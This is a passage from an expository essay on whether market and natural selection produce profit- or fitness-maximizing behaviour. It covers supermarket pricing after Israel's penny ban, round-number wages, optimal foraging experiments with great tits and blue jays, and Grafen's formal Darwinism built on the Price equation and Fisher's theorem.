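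*Firms Have Partial Knowledge* (2025), a research brief from BFI at the University of Chicago, summarizes what Strulov-Shlain found there. Before the ban, about 45 per cent of prices ended in 99 and almost none in 00. Afterwards, about 40 per cent moved to 90-endings, but 20 per cent moved to 00. A product that went from 4.99 to 5.00 sold 5 to 9 per cent less than one that went to 4.90.

This is close to Winter's problem of responses that no market has tested. "End prices in 99" and "stay just below the round number" produced the same prices while 99 was legal, so nothing that happened to a supermarket before the 2014 ban could have favoured one rule over the other. After the ban, a manager could use only the second rule to set prices.

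The error reduced profit by less than it reduced sales, because the higher price also earns more per item. Suppose a product costs the shop 3 shekels. At a price of 4.90, the shop sells 100 units and makes 190 shekels. At 5.00, it sells 7 per cent fewer units and makes 186. Over all products, Strulov-Shlain estimates that mispricing initially cost the supermarkets about 0.75 percentage points of profit.

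The chains corrected the mistake within a year. By then 00-endings had fallen to between 5 and 8 per cent of prices, and by 2018–19 to around 3 per cent. Chicago Booth Review's *A Lesson from Israel About Postpenny Pricing* (2026) puts the share of 90-endings after a year at 65 per cent. Among products that shops had first moved to a 00-ending, about 15 later switched to 90 for every one that kept its price. Some chains switched abruptly, which suggests a decision at head office. The same products in the same chains changed price, so firms going out of business played no visible part in the correction.

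The supermarkets' pricing even ended up slightly better than before the ban. So they had already been making mistakes, and they found out only because the law forced them to try other prices.

### Firms that ignored a lower fee

The supermarkets had to discover something about their customers, whereas firms in Mexico only had to accept a payments company's offer of a lower fee on the payments they took. Gertler, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *Do Behavioral Frictions Prevent Firms from Adopting Profitable Opportunities?*, randomized how the company made this offer to 33,978 firms. A reminder raised acceptance by 15 per cent, and announcing the reminder in advance raised it by another 7 per cent. Surveys suggest that firms trusted the offer more once the company had sent the reminder it promised. A deadline raised acceptance by 8 per cent among smaller firms but had no effect among larger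 ones.

A firm that accepts because of a reminder had already passed up a chance to save money. A satisficing or busy firm might well do that. The experiment doesn't test competition, and neither exit nor the firms' own search produced the improvement. But it shows that some firms don't take easy savings until an outsider prompts them, which is a problem for the view that the pursuit of profit corrects mistakes that selection is too slow to remove.

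### Why round-number wages survive

Employers in the United States pay exactly $10.00 an hour far more often than $9.90 or $10.10. Dube, Manning and Naidu (2025), in *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers*, find this pattern in payroll records from Minnesota, Oregon and Washington, so it is not just the result of people rounding their answers in surveys. Employers could still gain by paying $10.00 if workers saw it as much more than $9.90, just as shops gain from charging $4.99.

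Two experiments on an online job platform tested whether workers favor round-number pay by offering people randomly chosen amounts around 10 cents and around one dollar for the same task. More money attracted more workers, but there was no jump at the round numbers. Workers in Oregon also didn't become suddenly less likely to leave their jobs when pay reached $10.00. The rounding therefore seems to come from employers. The dip in the wage distribution around $10.00 suggests that some employers pay up to 8 per cent more or less than the wage that would maximize profit.

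How much this costs depends on how easily workers move. Suppose a worker produces $p$ an hour and the employer pays $w$. The number of people willing to work there is proportional to $w^{\eta}$, so a wage 1 per cent higher attracts about $\eta$ per cent more of them. Profit is proportional to

$$(p-w)\,w^{\eta},$$

which is highest at $w^* = \eta p/(1+\eta)$. Profit is flat near its peak, so an employer that misses the best wage by a small fraction $\omega$ loses a share of its profit of about

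$$\frac{\eta(1+\eta)}{2}\,\omega^2.$$

| Responsiveness of workers ($\eta$) | Profit lost when the wage is 8% off |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 4% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 35% |

In Oregon $\eta$ was between about 2 and 3, so these employers had considerable power over wages and lost 2 to 4 per cent of their profit. Allowing for a wider range of estimates, Dube and colleagues put the loss at 1 to 5 per cent. The same habit would do far more damage if workers moved more freely, because an employer with $\eta = 10$ keeps only about 9 per cent of what a worker produces, and overpaying by 8 per cent would take most of that.

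Some evidence suggests that competition selects against firms that pay round wages. Round wages were more common among Oregon firms that later disappeared, among small firms, and in industries with weaker management. Reyes (2024), in *Coarse Wage-Setting and Behavioral Firms*, found the same in Brazil, where about one firm in six hired every new worker at a salary divisible by ten. These firms were 1.1 percentage points more likely to close in a given year than comparable firms, and their workforces grew 3.4 points more slowly.

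Reyes acknowledges that firms with round salaries may be worse managed in general, in which case the round salaries are a symptom. Even if round salaries fully caused both gaps and no new firm adopted them, the firms using them would take about 15 years to lose half their weight relative to other firms. New firms do adopt them, so selection may work against round salaries without ever eliminating them.

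### How far apart are firms in one industry?

These studies each follow one decision, while productivity roughly measures how well a firm does everything together. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity* (2024) ranks plants by productivity in each of 86 manufacturing industries. In the average industry in 2021, the plant a quarter of the way from the top produced about 2.6 times as much per hour of work as the plant a quarter of the way from the bottom. Part of this gap exists because some plants have more machines, but the higher-ranked plant still produced about 1.7 times as much per unit of all inputs combined.

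These gaps have widened since 1987, when they were about 2.3 and 1.6. They should be narrow if selection quickly removed inferior plants. Very small plants do not explain the gaps, because the 2021 gap in output per hour is almost as large when plants are weighted by hours worked.

But the figures measure output by revenue, so a plant that charges more looks more productive. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2005) avoided this problem in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, the working paper behind a well-known 2008 article, by studying products that differ little between makers, such as ready-mixed concrete, white bread, ice and sugar. The US census recorded physical quantities as well as revenue for these products, so they could separate a plant's physical efficiency from the demand it faced, meaning how much it sold beyond what its price would predict.

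About 20 per cent of plants closed in the five years between censuses. A plant one standard deviation more efficient than average was 1.2 percentage points less likely to close, while a plant with demand one standard deviation above average was 5 points less likely to close. An efficient concrete plant in a town where little is being built can easily fail while an inefficient one near a construction boom survives.

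Friedman's argument predicts this, since markets select on profit and profit depends partly on demand. The finding is a bigger problem for the view, held by Manne and Zywicki, that a firm's survival shows its methods are efficient. The older revenue figures also understated the effect of efficiency, because efficient plants tend to charge less and so look less productive in revenue terms than they are.

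Foster and colleagues also measured how much selection adds to productivity growth. Over five years, average productivity in these industries rose by 5.1 per cent. Between 3.4 and 4 points of this came from plants that stayed open and improved. Replacing closing plants with new ones added about 1.35 points, roughly a quarter. That is more than the car dealer evidence suggests, perhaps because five years gives exit more time and because an inefficient plant loses more than a dealer with the wrong contract. Still, most of the growth came from improvement inside firms. Huffman and colleagues cite a similar result by Matthew Backus for ready-mixed concrete, where competition raised productivity through changes within firms and not through selection.

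### Are the surviving mistakes too small to matter?

The earlier defence of Friedman, that selection is slow only when little is at stake, fits the car dealers fairly well. The average dealer in the bonus programme made about 262,000 dollars a year from its contract, so even a dealer that picked the wrong contract could easily pass Alchian's test of positive profit. Bonuses of this kind typically bring in 15 to 20 per cent of a dealership's gross profit, so the average mistake costs about 1 per cent of an average participant's gross profit. The share is larger for a small dealer, and larger still when measured against profit after staff and rent. Even if such a mistake slowed a firm's growth by 1 per cent a year, selection would need centuries to remove it.

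The pattern of mistakes also supports this defence. Dealers who stood to gain 100,000 dollars or more from the high-bonus contract rarely failed to choose it. When the low-bonus contract was better by nearly 20,000 dollars, about half still chose the high-bonus one. People seem to take more care when more money is at stake, although larger dealers may just have better managers.

The supermarkets fit this explanation less well, because their error also cost little but was mostly gone within a year. Weak selection can explain why a mistake lasts, but how quickly it disappears seems to depend much more on whether anyone in the firm notices it.

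Some lasting mistakes are also expensive. Dube and colleagues cite work by Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow on US retail chains that lose 10 to 12 per cent of profit by charging the same prices in rich and poor neighbourhoods. Chains may do this partly to protect their reputation, but Dube and colleagues think inertia is the main reason.

Mistakes that cost an employer little profit can also make an economist's predictions wrong, as they did with the markup firms. An employer that gives up 2 per cent of its profit may be paying a wage 8 per cent away from the predicted one. It may also respond differently to a change in policy. The textbook employer would pass on part of a small payroll tax to its workers by paying them less, but Dube and colleagues expect an employer that likes round numbers to keep paying 10.00 and bear the whole tax itself.

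## Do foraging animals behave as if maximizing their rate of gain?

Economists studying car dealers had to work out afterwards what each contract would have paid, but a biologist studying a bird can set the food rewards herself. She can cut mealworms to size, time how long the bird takes to eat each piece and control how often pieces appear. She can then calculate what a bird gathering food as fast as possible would do, and compare that with what the real bird does.

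Biologists have built models of this kind since 1966, under the name optimal foraging theory. Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, describes their three parts. The decision is the choice the model lets the animal make, such as whether to attack an insect it has just found. The currency is the quantity the model assumes the animal maximizes, usually the energy it gains minus the energy it burns, per unit of time. The constraints are the limits the animal works under, such as being unable to search for one insect while eating another. Stephens dislikes the word "optimal" because readers take it to mean there is a single best way to forage, when a model gives the best choice only for its own currency and constraints.

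Natural selection is the reason to expect animals to forage optimally. An animal that feeds faster has more energy for raising young and more time for mating and watching for predators, so faster feeders should spread until no better variant is available. But selection acts on fitness, an individual's ability to contribute to the next generation, and energy per minute is only a proxy for it. Pyke (2019), in *Optimal Foraging Theory*, explains that biologists need a proxy because it is impractical to make birds stay longer in each bush and then count their offspring. He thinks energy is a reasonable proxy for an animal that drinks nectar, does little else at the time and has no predators nearby, but a poor one for an animal whose foods differ in nutrients or contain toxins. Separately, most population geneticists doubt that selection maximizes even fitness, according to Birch in *Natural selection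 and the maximization of fitness*.

### Which prey to take

The simplest model concerns an animal that meets prey one at a time and must decide whether to eat each item or keep looking. During one unit of searching it meets $\lambda_i$ items of type $i$ and attacks a fraction $p_i$ of them. Each gives energy $e_i$ and takes time $h_i$ to handle, and the animal can't search during that time. Its rate of gain is therefore

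$$R = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i p_i e_i}{1 + \sum_i \lambda_i p_i h_i}.$$

Suppose the better prey yields 10 units of energy, takes 2 units of time to handle and turns up 0.5 times per unit of search time. An animal that eats only this prey gains $5/2 = 2.5$ units of energy per unit of time. A poorer item yields 6 and takes 3 to handle. The animal should refuse it, because it could expect to gain 7.5 in that time by searching on. If the better prey turns up at a rate of only 0.2, an animal that eats nothing else gains $2/1.4$, or about 1.43, per unit of time. It could then expect to gain only about 4.3 in 3 units of time, so it should accept the poorer item.

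Writing $R_1$ for the rate from the better prey alone, we can rearrange the formula for two types as

$$R = \frac{(1+\lambda_1 h_1)\,R_1 + (\lambda_2 p_2 h_2)\,\dfrac{e_2}{h_2}}{(1+\lambda_1 h_1) + \lambda_2 p_2 h_2}.$$

This is a weighted average of $R_1$ and $e_2/h_2$, the energy that the poorer prey gives per unit of handling time. Including the poorer prey raises the average only if $e_2/h_2$ is greater than $R_1$. The abundance of the poorer prey, $\lambda_2$, affects only the weight, so whether the animal should refuse it doesn't depend on how common it is. The fraction attacked, $p_2$, also affects only the weight, so the animal does best by attacking either all of the poorer prey it meets or none. The table shows the rate of gain when the animal meets one poorer item per unit of search time.

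| Rate of meeting better prey | Refuses all poorer prey | Takes half | Takes all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.20 |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 1.94 | 1.96 |
| 0.2 | 1.43 | 1.72 | 1.82 |

In *Optimal prey selection in the Great Tit (Parus major)*, Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues (1977) tested this on five captive great tits, small European songbirds. A moving belt carried profitable and less profitable pieces of mealworm past each bird. The birds took both kinds when both were rare, but when the profitable kind came more often, they ignored the poorer kind, however much of it went by. The model had predicted that the amount of the poorer kind would make no difference, which is its less obvious prediction because one might expect a bird to eat more of whatever is in front of it.

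The birds did not switch from one policy to the other in a single step, though. In between, they took some of the poorer pieces and left others, whereas the model predicts that they take all or none. Krebs and colleagues suggested that the birds were sampling, or spending some time checking what was available. They also wrote that they could not tell deliberate sampling from mistakes without a specific model of sampling (recalled in Sridhar's 2017 interview with John Krebs, *Revisiting Krebs et al. 1977*). Mistakes would have reduced the birds' gain only slightly near the point where the best policy changes, which in the example is a rate of one third. At a rate of 0.3, an animal that takes only half the poorer prey loses about 1 per cent of its possible gain. Stephens had shown that the all-or-none prediction disappears if a model allows any variation in an animal's choices.

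Krebs told Sridhar that other researchers had since corrected the theory, and that one group had been unable to repeat the results in full. That group, Berec, Krivan and Berec (2003, *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*), also used a belt with two kinds of mealworm. They sent the pieces past in random order, as the model assumes, whereas in some earlier experiments the birds could have learned what was coming next. The great tits ate the better prey in 95 per cent of cases. In 77 per cent of cases, the amount of poorer prey they ate did not differ statistically from what they would have eaten by always attacking it.

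The 77 per cent isn't a failure rate, because the model also predicts that a bird will take everything when good prey is scarce, and a small sample can hide real selectivity. It still makes the 1977 result look less secure. The model's best-supported prediction is that birds take the good prey, which almost any theory of feeding would also predict.

### When to leave a patch

Food often comes in patches that an animal gradually uses up as it feeds. A hummingbird gets nectar quickly from a fresh flower and then more and more slowly. It spends most of its day flying between flowers if it leaves each one too soon, and feeding at nearly empty ones if it stays too long.

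Eric Charnov worked out the best compromise in 1973 and published it in 1976. If an animal gains $g(t)$ by staying for time $t$ and needs time $T$ to reach the next patch, its overall rate is $g(t)/(T+t)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$g'(t) = \frac{g(t)}{T+t}.$$

An animal should leave a patch of food when its rate of gain there has fallen to its average rate over the whole trip. Biologists call this the marginal value theorem, and it resembles the rule that a firm should expand until one more unit earns only what it costs.

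To get a number, suppose the gain is

$$g(t) = \frac{Gt}{t+h},$$

where $G$ is all the food in the patch and $h$ is the time needed to collect half of it. Then $g'(t) = Gh/(t+h)^2$, and the condition simplifies to $h(T+t) = t(t+h)$, so

$$t^* = \sqrt{Th}.$$

With $h = 5$ and a journey of 20, the best stay is 10. If the patch holds 90 units of food, the animal collects 60 of them in a trip lasting 30, an average of 2 per unit of time, which is also its rate of gain at the moment it leaves. With a journey of 5, the best stay is 5, and the animal leaves half the food behind because the next patch is closer.

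Pyke's second prediction is that animals should spend less time in each patch when the habitat is better. In this formula, whether that holds depends on what "better" means. Doubling the food in every patch doesn't change the length of the stay, because $G$ has dropped out, but making the food quicker to collect lowers $h$ and shortens the stay. An animal should also leave a poor patch sooner than it leaves the surrounding patches. If the animal in the example finds a rare patch with 45 units of food, its rate of gain there will fall to its usual average of 2 after about 5.6 units of time.

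Researchers at Oxford tested the theory on birds in aviaries with artificial patches. Krebs and others found in 1974 that birds spent less time per patch in a better habitat, and Cowie found in 1977 that great tits stayed longer when travel took longer. Cowie's first model, which assumed that travelling and searching burn energy at the same rate, predicted shorter stays than he observed. The predictions fitted when he allowed the rates to differ. In the example, if travelling burns one more unit of energy per unit of time than searching does, the best stay rises from 10 to about 13, because a bird that uses more energy on each journey does better to collect more food before the next one.

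Other animals that miss the predicted time also tend to stay too long. One possible reason is that leaving late lowers the rate of gain less than leaving early does. With a journey of 20, leaving after 5 instead of 10 lowers the rate by 10 per cent, but leaving after 15 lowers it by less than 4. An animal that can't judge the moment exactly therefore does better to leave too late than too early.

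### How well have the predictions held up?

In their 1977 review, *Optimal foraging*, Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov concluded that the data supported the simple models reasonably well. In 1986, Stephens and Krebs tabulated 125 studies and found a clear quantitative fit in only 11, even though they accepted each researcher's own interpretation of the results. About 64 per cent of the studies were not designed to test quantitative predictions. If all 11 fits came from the remaining 45 studies, about one in four of those studies fit the predictions.

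Predictions about the direction of an effect did much better. Stephens knew of only two exceptions to the rule that animals stay longer in a patch when travel takes longer. In one, travel time made no difference, and in the other, the effect lasted when it should have stopped. He thought the rule might be the most general finding from two decades of modelling in behavioural ecology. Russell Gray, a severe critic of these models, found that over 75 per cent of the relevant studies supported the prediction that animals prefer prey with more energy per unit of handling time, but he called that prediction trivially obvious. Thomas Schoener replied that before the theory existed, ecologists had mainly argued about whether animals were selective at all.

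The shape of the gain curve may explain part of this pattern. An animal that stays for 15 instead of the predicted 10 loses less than 4 per cent of its possible food. The markup firms also lost little by missing the optimum after a small tax. Selection is weak near the top of a flat curve, so there is no strong reason to expect animals to match the predicted time exactly. The direction of change is a safer prediction, because longer travel favours longer stays in every version of the model that maximizes the rate of gain.

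Some of the tests were also poor. Dunning, in *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models*, found that nearly every assumption of the patch models he examined failed in at least some of the studies he discussed. When an assumption fails, a wrong prediction doesn't show that the animal is maximizing something else, and a correct prediction may be luck.

There is stronger evidence against rate of gain as the currency. An animal that maximized its average rate of gain would not care how variable its food supply was, but real animals do. Caraco and colleagues offered yellow-eyed juncos, small American birds, a choice between a certain and a variable amount of food with the same average. Birds that were getting enough to maintain their weight preferred the certain amount, while hungry ones preferred the variable one. This makes sense if they were minimizing the risk of starving. Suppose one option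 always gives 10 seeds and another gives 0 or 20 with equal chances. A bird that needs 8 seeds to survive the night should take the certain 10, but one that needs 12 should gamble, because 10 would not be enough. The pattern may not be general, since early results suggested that bananaquits, a tropical species, do not switch in this way.

Animals also often prefer a small reward now to a larger one later, even when the next choice comes at the same time either way and waiting would bring in more food overall. The usual explanation is that in nature a rival or predator may interrupt the wait. Stephens finds the preference too strong for this to explain it fully, because the experiments contained no interruptions. In his own experiments, honeybees passed up immediate gains for larger ones later, as rate maximizers should. He moved from defending rate maximization to the looser claim that foragers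 tend to choose more food in less time. Pyke similarly concluded in 2019 that the theory had succeeded qualitatively but less so quantitatively.

### Rules of thumb

Charnov's theorem describes the best moment to leave a patch but not how an animal could find it. A bird has no access to the gain curve, and when food comes one insect at a time, there is no smooth rate for it to monitor. Biologists have therefore looked for simpler rules an animal could follow, such as leaving after catching a fixed number of prey, after a fixed time there, or after a certain time without a catch.

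The best rule for leaving a patch depends on how the prey are distributed, as Iwasa and colleagues showed in 1981. If every patch holds the same number of prey, counting captures works well. If the number varies a great deal, a long stretch without a capture is a better sign that the patch is empty. If the prey are scattered at random, so that the number per patch follows a Poisson distribution, leaving after a fixed time works well.

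Stephens describes an experiment in which Kamil, Yoerg and Clements tested blue jays on a problem with a known best answer. A good patch delivered prey at a steady rate until it ran out after three, six or nine items, depending on the treatment, while a mediocre patch never ran out. Each jay faced the same number, often for up to two months, so it should have learned to count its prey and switch patches as soon as it reached that number. The jays did use the number, but they also seemed to wait for a run of failures to find prey before leaving.

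The birds got less food because of the extra waiting, but a bird that only counted prey would have done badly if the number had changed. Suppose prey in a patch come one per second until they run out, and the next patch is 10 seconds away. The table compares two simple rules with a forager that always knows how many prey there are.

| Prey in each patch | Best possible rate | Leave after 6 prey | Leave 3 seconds after the last prey |
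|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 | Never leaves | 0.19 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

In a forest where every patch holds six prey, a bird that leaves each patch after catching six behaves exactly as if it were maximizing its rate of gain, and an observer there could not tell that it was only counting. If the patches come to hold three prey, the same bird stays in the first patch it empties, waiting for a fourth. A bird that leaves after three seconds without a catch never reaches the maximum rate, but it does tolerably well in all three forests.

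A biologist can say that the second bird fails to maximize, which is true in each forest taken separately. Or she can say that it follows a good rule for a bird that may find itself in any of the forests, which applies the as-if claim to the rule rather than to each choice. The second description is often more useful, because selection has acted on how the rule performed across all the conditions the bird's ancestors met. But it needs evidence about those conditions, and it gives no reason to expect sensible behaviour in a situation that none of those ancestors faced.

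### Can a foraging model fail?

Critics of the theory have attacked this freedom to redescribe an animal. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made the best-known attack in 1979, in a paper named after the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice. A spandrel is the tapering space between arches that hold up a dome. Anyone who rests a dome on arches gets spandrels, though the mosaics in St Mark's fit these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect had created the spaces to hold them. Gould and Lewontin thought many traits of organisms were by-products of this kind. They complained that biologists assumed every trait was an adaptation and, when one adaptive story failed, replaced it with another.

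The great tits' partial preferences may be adaptive if the birds eat some poor mealworms as a way of sampling. But they may also eat some because they can't always tell the two kinds apart, in which case the habit would have no function. An experimenter could separate these explanations, because sampling should become rarer after weeks on an unchanging belt, while confusion should become rarer when the two kinds look more different.

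Some biologists complain that Gould and Lewontin were attacking a straw man. Wilson thinks their description fits Friedman, because Friedman assumed that selection had produced maximizers and never considered other explanations, adaptive or not. Wilson advises starting with an adaptive hypothesis and testing it while continuing to consider alternatives.

Pierce and Ollason (1987), in *Eight Reasons Why Optimal Foraging Theory Is a Complete Waste of Time*, argued that it is impossible to test whether an animal's behaviour is optimal. For example, a bird that looks up for hawks eats more slowly than it could. A biologist can say that it is maximizing its food intake while staying safe, but she had no way to know beforehand that this was the right activity to study. Pierce and Ollason argued that, with hindsight, one can always find some function that an animal's behaviour optimizes. They also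 pointed out that the function changes as an organ or habit evolves, so it makes no sense to picture evolution as working on one fixed problem.

That last point is a good objection to reading a foraging model as an account of the past. It is a weaker objection to the claim that birds which now depart from the predicted behaviour gather less food and leave fewer young. A biologist can also vary the danger from hawks separately from the food. If she puts identical trays of seeds in the open and under cover, the extra seeds that birds leave in the more dangerous place show how much food they will give up for safety. She can use that figure to predict what they will do when she changes the food.

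Pierce and Ollason's complaint about Cowie is harder to answer. His great tits stayed longer than his model predicted, so he added a difference in energy use to the model, and the new prediction fitted. They thought he should then have measured that energy use. They compared this kind of repair to the work of early astronomers, who predicted the planets' movements very accurately by adding extra circles, called epicycles, to a model with the earth at the centre.

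A repair like Cowie's is better than an excuse because it can be tested, though it remains a guess until someone tests it. In the patch example, a biologist who sees a stay of 13 instead of 10 can infer that travelling burns one extra unit of energy per unit of time, then check this by measuring how much energy the bird uses in flight. The repaired model also predicts that the best stay for a journey of 5 will be about 5.6, so a stay of 8 would count against it. If the biologist explained that result by adding another penalty to the model, and then another, the comparison with epicycles would be fair.

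Stearns and Schmid-Hempel (1987), in *Evolutionary Insights Should Not Be Wasted*, replied that the critics had misunderstood the logic of optimization models. They denied that the theory was circular, since "fitness" has a definite technical meaning in any particular model, even if biologists use the word loosely in conversation. But they agreed with some of the later points on the list, which concern how researchers had tested foraging models.

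John Maynard Smith had already conceded in 1978 that modellers in these studies assume animals are optimal, and test only a hypothesis about what the behaviour is for and what limits it. Pierce and Ollason went too far in concluding that there can then be no evidence for optimal foraging. When a model's surprising prediction turns out to be right, this gives some support to all the model's assumptions, including optimality. The support is weaker when a crude rule would produce the same behaviour, as it does for the bird that counts to six.

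Maynard Smith's description fits the best of the experiments well. With the juncos, maximizing the average and avoiding starvation predicted different choices, and the birds' choices were evidence against maximizing the average. This finding didn't require proof that juncos are optimal. But such an experiment can only rank the currencies that somebody has thought of, and a bird following a simple rule such as "gamble when hungry" would have made the same choices.

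## What did Grafen's formal Darwinism prove?

A biologist calculating how long a great tit should stay in a feeding patch assumes that selection has made the bird good at leaving descendants. Population geneticists, who study how gene frequencies change from one generation to the next, have theorems that cast doubt on this assumption. Birch cites a 1964 model by P. A. P. Moran in which two genes affect fitness and the population's average fitness falls, even though selection is the only force acting.

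The Oxford zoologist Alan Grafen has been trying since 1999 to show that the field biologists nevertheless have a point. He calls this the formal Darwinism project. *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization* (Grafen 2008) gives the most accessible version of the mathematics. He thinks the two groups mean different things by maximization. Geneticists ask whether a population's average fitness always rises, while field biologists ask whether an individual bird does the best it can with its options.

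### The Price equation

The genetic half of Grafen's argument is an equation that George Price published in 1970. Price had worked on the Manhattan Project and as a science journalist before he turned to evolutionary theory, according to *Price's equation made clear*.

Take one version of a gene. For each individual $i$, let $p_i$ be its frequency within that individual, which is 0, ½ or 1 in a species with two copies of each gene. Let $w_i$ be the number of the individual's eggs or sperm that end up in offspring (its successful gametes), and let $\Delta p_i$ be the gene's frequency in those gametes minus its frequency in the parent. Bars denote averages over the population. The gene's frequency among the offspring is then

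$$\bar p' = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(p_i+\Delta p_i)}{\sum_i w_i},$$

and subtracting $\bar p$ from both sides and rearranging gives

$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar p = \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, p_i) + \mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta p_i).$$

Here $\Delta\bar p$ is the change in the gene's overall frequency and E is an average over individuals. The covariance is positive when individuals with more copies of the gene tend to leave more gametes.

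| Individual | Gene frequency $p_i$ | Successful gametes $w_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | ½ | 2 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

In this population $\bar p$ is ½ and $\bar w$ is 2. The average of $w_i p_i$ is 4/3, so the covariance is 4/3 − 1 = 1/3. If one of B's two gametes carries the gene and the other doesn't, the last term is zero and the gene's frequency rises by 1/6 to 2/3, which matches a direct count of four carriers among the six gametes. If both of B's gametes carry the gene, the last term is also 1/3 and the frequency rises to 5/6.

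The equation is bookkeeping, so it holds for any gene and for any weighted sum of gene frequencies, which Grafen calls a p-score. But it can't predict evolution over many generations, because applying it to the next generation would require knowing how the six gametes paired up.

### What Fisher's theorem says

In 1930 Ronald Fisher had tried to connect gene frequencies with improvement. His "fundamental theorem of natural selection" states that fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. As we saw, average fitness rises at that rate when each type's fitness is constant. Geneticists long thought Fisher meant that average fitness always rises at that rate, and concluded that he was wrong. In 1972 Price argued that Fisher had meant only one part of the change in average fitness.

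Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, derives this reading in a few lines. Let $b_i$ now be the average effect of gene $i$ on fitness, which is its coefficient when one regresses fitness on genes in the current population. Average fitness is the sum of $b_i\bar p_i$ over all genes, if we treat the constant in the regression as a gene that everybody carries. The change in average fitness over a generation is then

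$$\Delta\bar w = \sum_i b_i\,\Delta\bar p_i + \sum_i \bar p_i'\,\Delta b_i.$$

The first sum is the change that would have happened if every gene had kept its effect. By Fisher's theorem, it equals the additive genetic variance in fitness (the variance that the average effects account for) divided by average fitness, so it can't be negative. The second sum can be negative and can outweigh the first.

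The Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier shows how this happens, because the change in the average growth rate splits in the same way. When half the population are defectors, defectors grow faster than cooperators by 1.5, and the variance in growth rates is 0.56. Fisher's part of the change is therefore +0.56 per unit of time. But as defectors spread, everyone meets fewer cooperators, which lowers the average by 1.31 per unit of time, so overall it falls by 0.75.

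Lehmann and Rousset (2014), in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, point out that average fitness is always one if population size is constant and fitness means an individual's number of offspring in the next generation. The two parts must then cancel exactly, however well adapted the organisms become.

Frank and Birch disagree about whether the first part is the effect of natural selection and the rest is due to something else. Frank thinks this is a reasonable way to isolate a cause, much as a physicist isolates gravity from friction when describing a falling body. Birch objects that selection often changes the average effects of genes too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the loss of 1.31 happens only because selection is spreading defectors. Birch seems right if the aim is to find out whether selection improves this population, because the answer has to include that loss. Frank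 accepts that the theorem leaves out some of selection's effect on average fitness, and doubts that the two sides will ever agree about causes.

*The purpose of adaptation* makes the more modest claim that the theorem shows that maximizing fitness is what organisms appear to be for, but doesn't show that they fully succeed. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020) adds terms to Fisher's theorem to get the total change in average fitness. The added terms show that Fisher's part covers only selection that pushes a trait in one direction and leaves out selection that keeps a trait near an intermediate value.

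### Grafen's four links

For the other half of his argument, Grafen borrows the optimization program from economics. It consists of a set $X$ of available phenotypes, meaning features of body or behaviour, and a function $f$ that gives each one a value. The problem is

$$\max_{x \in X} f(x).$$

$X$ contains the options allowed by the constraints on what the animal's body can do, what it can know, and what mutations can produce. In the patch model, $X$ contains the possible lengths of stay and $f$ is the rate of gain. Writing the problem down lets a biologist discuss it without claiming that any animal solves it. It also shows why average fitness was a poor match for the field biologist's idea. Maximizing a population's average fitness would require choosing its gene frequencies, which an individual bird cannot do.

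Grafen connects the two halves with two definitions. There is *scope for selection* if we expect the average of some possible p-score to change by the next generation. There is *potential for selection* if some phenotype in $X$ would spread once an individual had it.

Suppose a plant can flower in week 1, 2 or 3, leaving 2, 4 or 3 successful gametes respectively. Grafen first proved the following links in 2002.

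1. If every individual has the best available phenotype, there is neither scope nor potential for selection. This is a population that flowers only in week 2.
2. If all individuals do equally well but could do better, there is no scope for selection, but there is potential. If every plant flowers in week 3, nothing changes until one flowers in week 2.
3. If some individuals do better than others, there is scope for selection, and each gene's frequency changes by its covariance with relative fitness. In a mixture of week 2 and week 3 plants, genes that go with week 2 spread.
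4. If there is neither scope nor potential for selection, every individual has the best available phenotype.

The last link follows from the others, but Grafen's direct proof shows how the argument works. Suppose inheritance is fair, so the last term of the Price equation drops out, and suppose there is no scope for selection. Then the covariance of fitness with every possible p-score is zero. Consider the p-score that is 1 for a single individual $h$ and 0 for everyone else. In a population of $n$, its covariance with fitness is $(w_h - \bar w)/n$, so $h$ must have exactly average fitness. The same holds for every individual, so all are equally fit.

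Now give $h$ a different phenotype from $X$ that changes her number of successful gametes by $\delta$. The covariance becomes

$$\frac{n-1}{n^2}\,\delta.$$

If $\delta$ were positive, this p-score would increase, and there would be potential for selection. Since there is no such potential, no phenotype in $X$ does better than the one $h$ already has. This is true of every individual, so they have all solved the optimization program.

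Grafen admits that neither this result nor its converse is very surprising. He thinks the careful wording is worthwhile because it shows what has to change in more complicated cases.

### Luck and other assumptions

The first complication is luck. One might expect organisms to maximize their average number of successful gametes, but Grafen finds that this is the wrong quantity. Let $s$ stand for everything that chance decides, from the weather to which genes enter which sperm, and let $\tau_s$ be its probability. The links then hold for

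$$\sum_s \tau_s\,\frac{w_i^s}{\bar w^s},$$

an individual's expected success relative to the population average under the same conditions.

Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and individuals average 4 successful gametes in a good year and 2 in a bad one. A risky phenotype that leaves 8 in a good year and 0 in a bad one averages 4, while a safe one that leaves 4 and 3 averages 3.5. But relative to the population average in each year, the risky phenotype's success averages (2 + 0)/2 = 1, and the safe one's averages (1 + 1.5)/2 = 1.25. Selection favours the safe one, because an extra gamete is a larger share of the next generation when everyone else leaves few. Investors whose wealth multiplies from year to year have a similar reason to avoid large losses.

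The 2008 proofs need several assumptions:

- Inheritance is fair, there is no mutation, and all the genes follow the same pattern of inheritance. Genes on the Y chromosome, which only males pass on, would have a different maximand.
- An individual's success depends on its own phenotype and on luck, but not on what others do.
- Everyone faces the same problem. Lightning may kill one plant and spare another, but plants with the same phenotype must run the same risk. There are no classes such as male and female.
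- Generations do not overlap.

Grafen leaves out mutation, and expects that a realistic, small rate of it would make little difference. Birch finds the omission more worrying, because the long-run outcome of evolution depends heavily on what mutation can produce. Other papers in the project relax some of the assumptions, including the one about social behaviour.

### Do populations reach the optimum?

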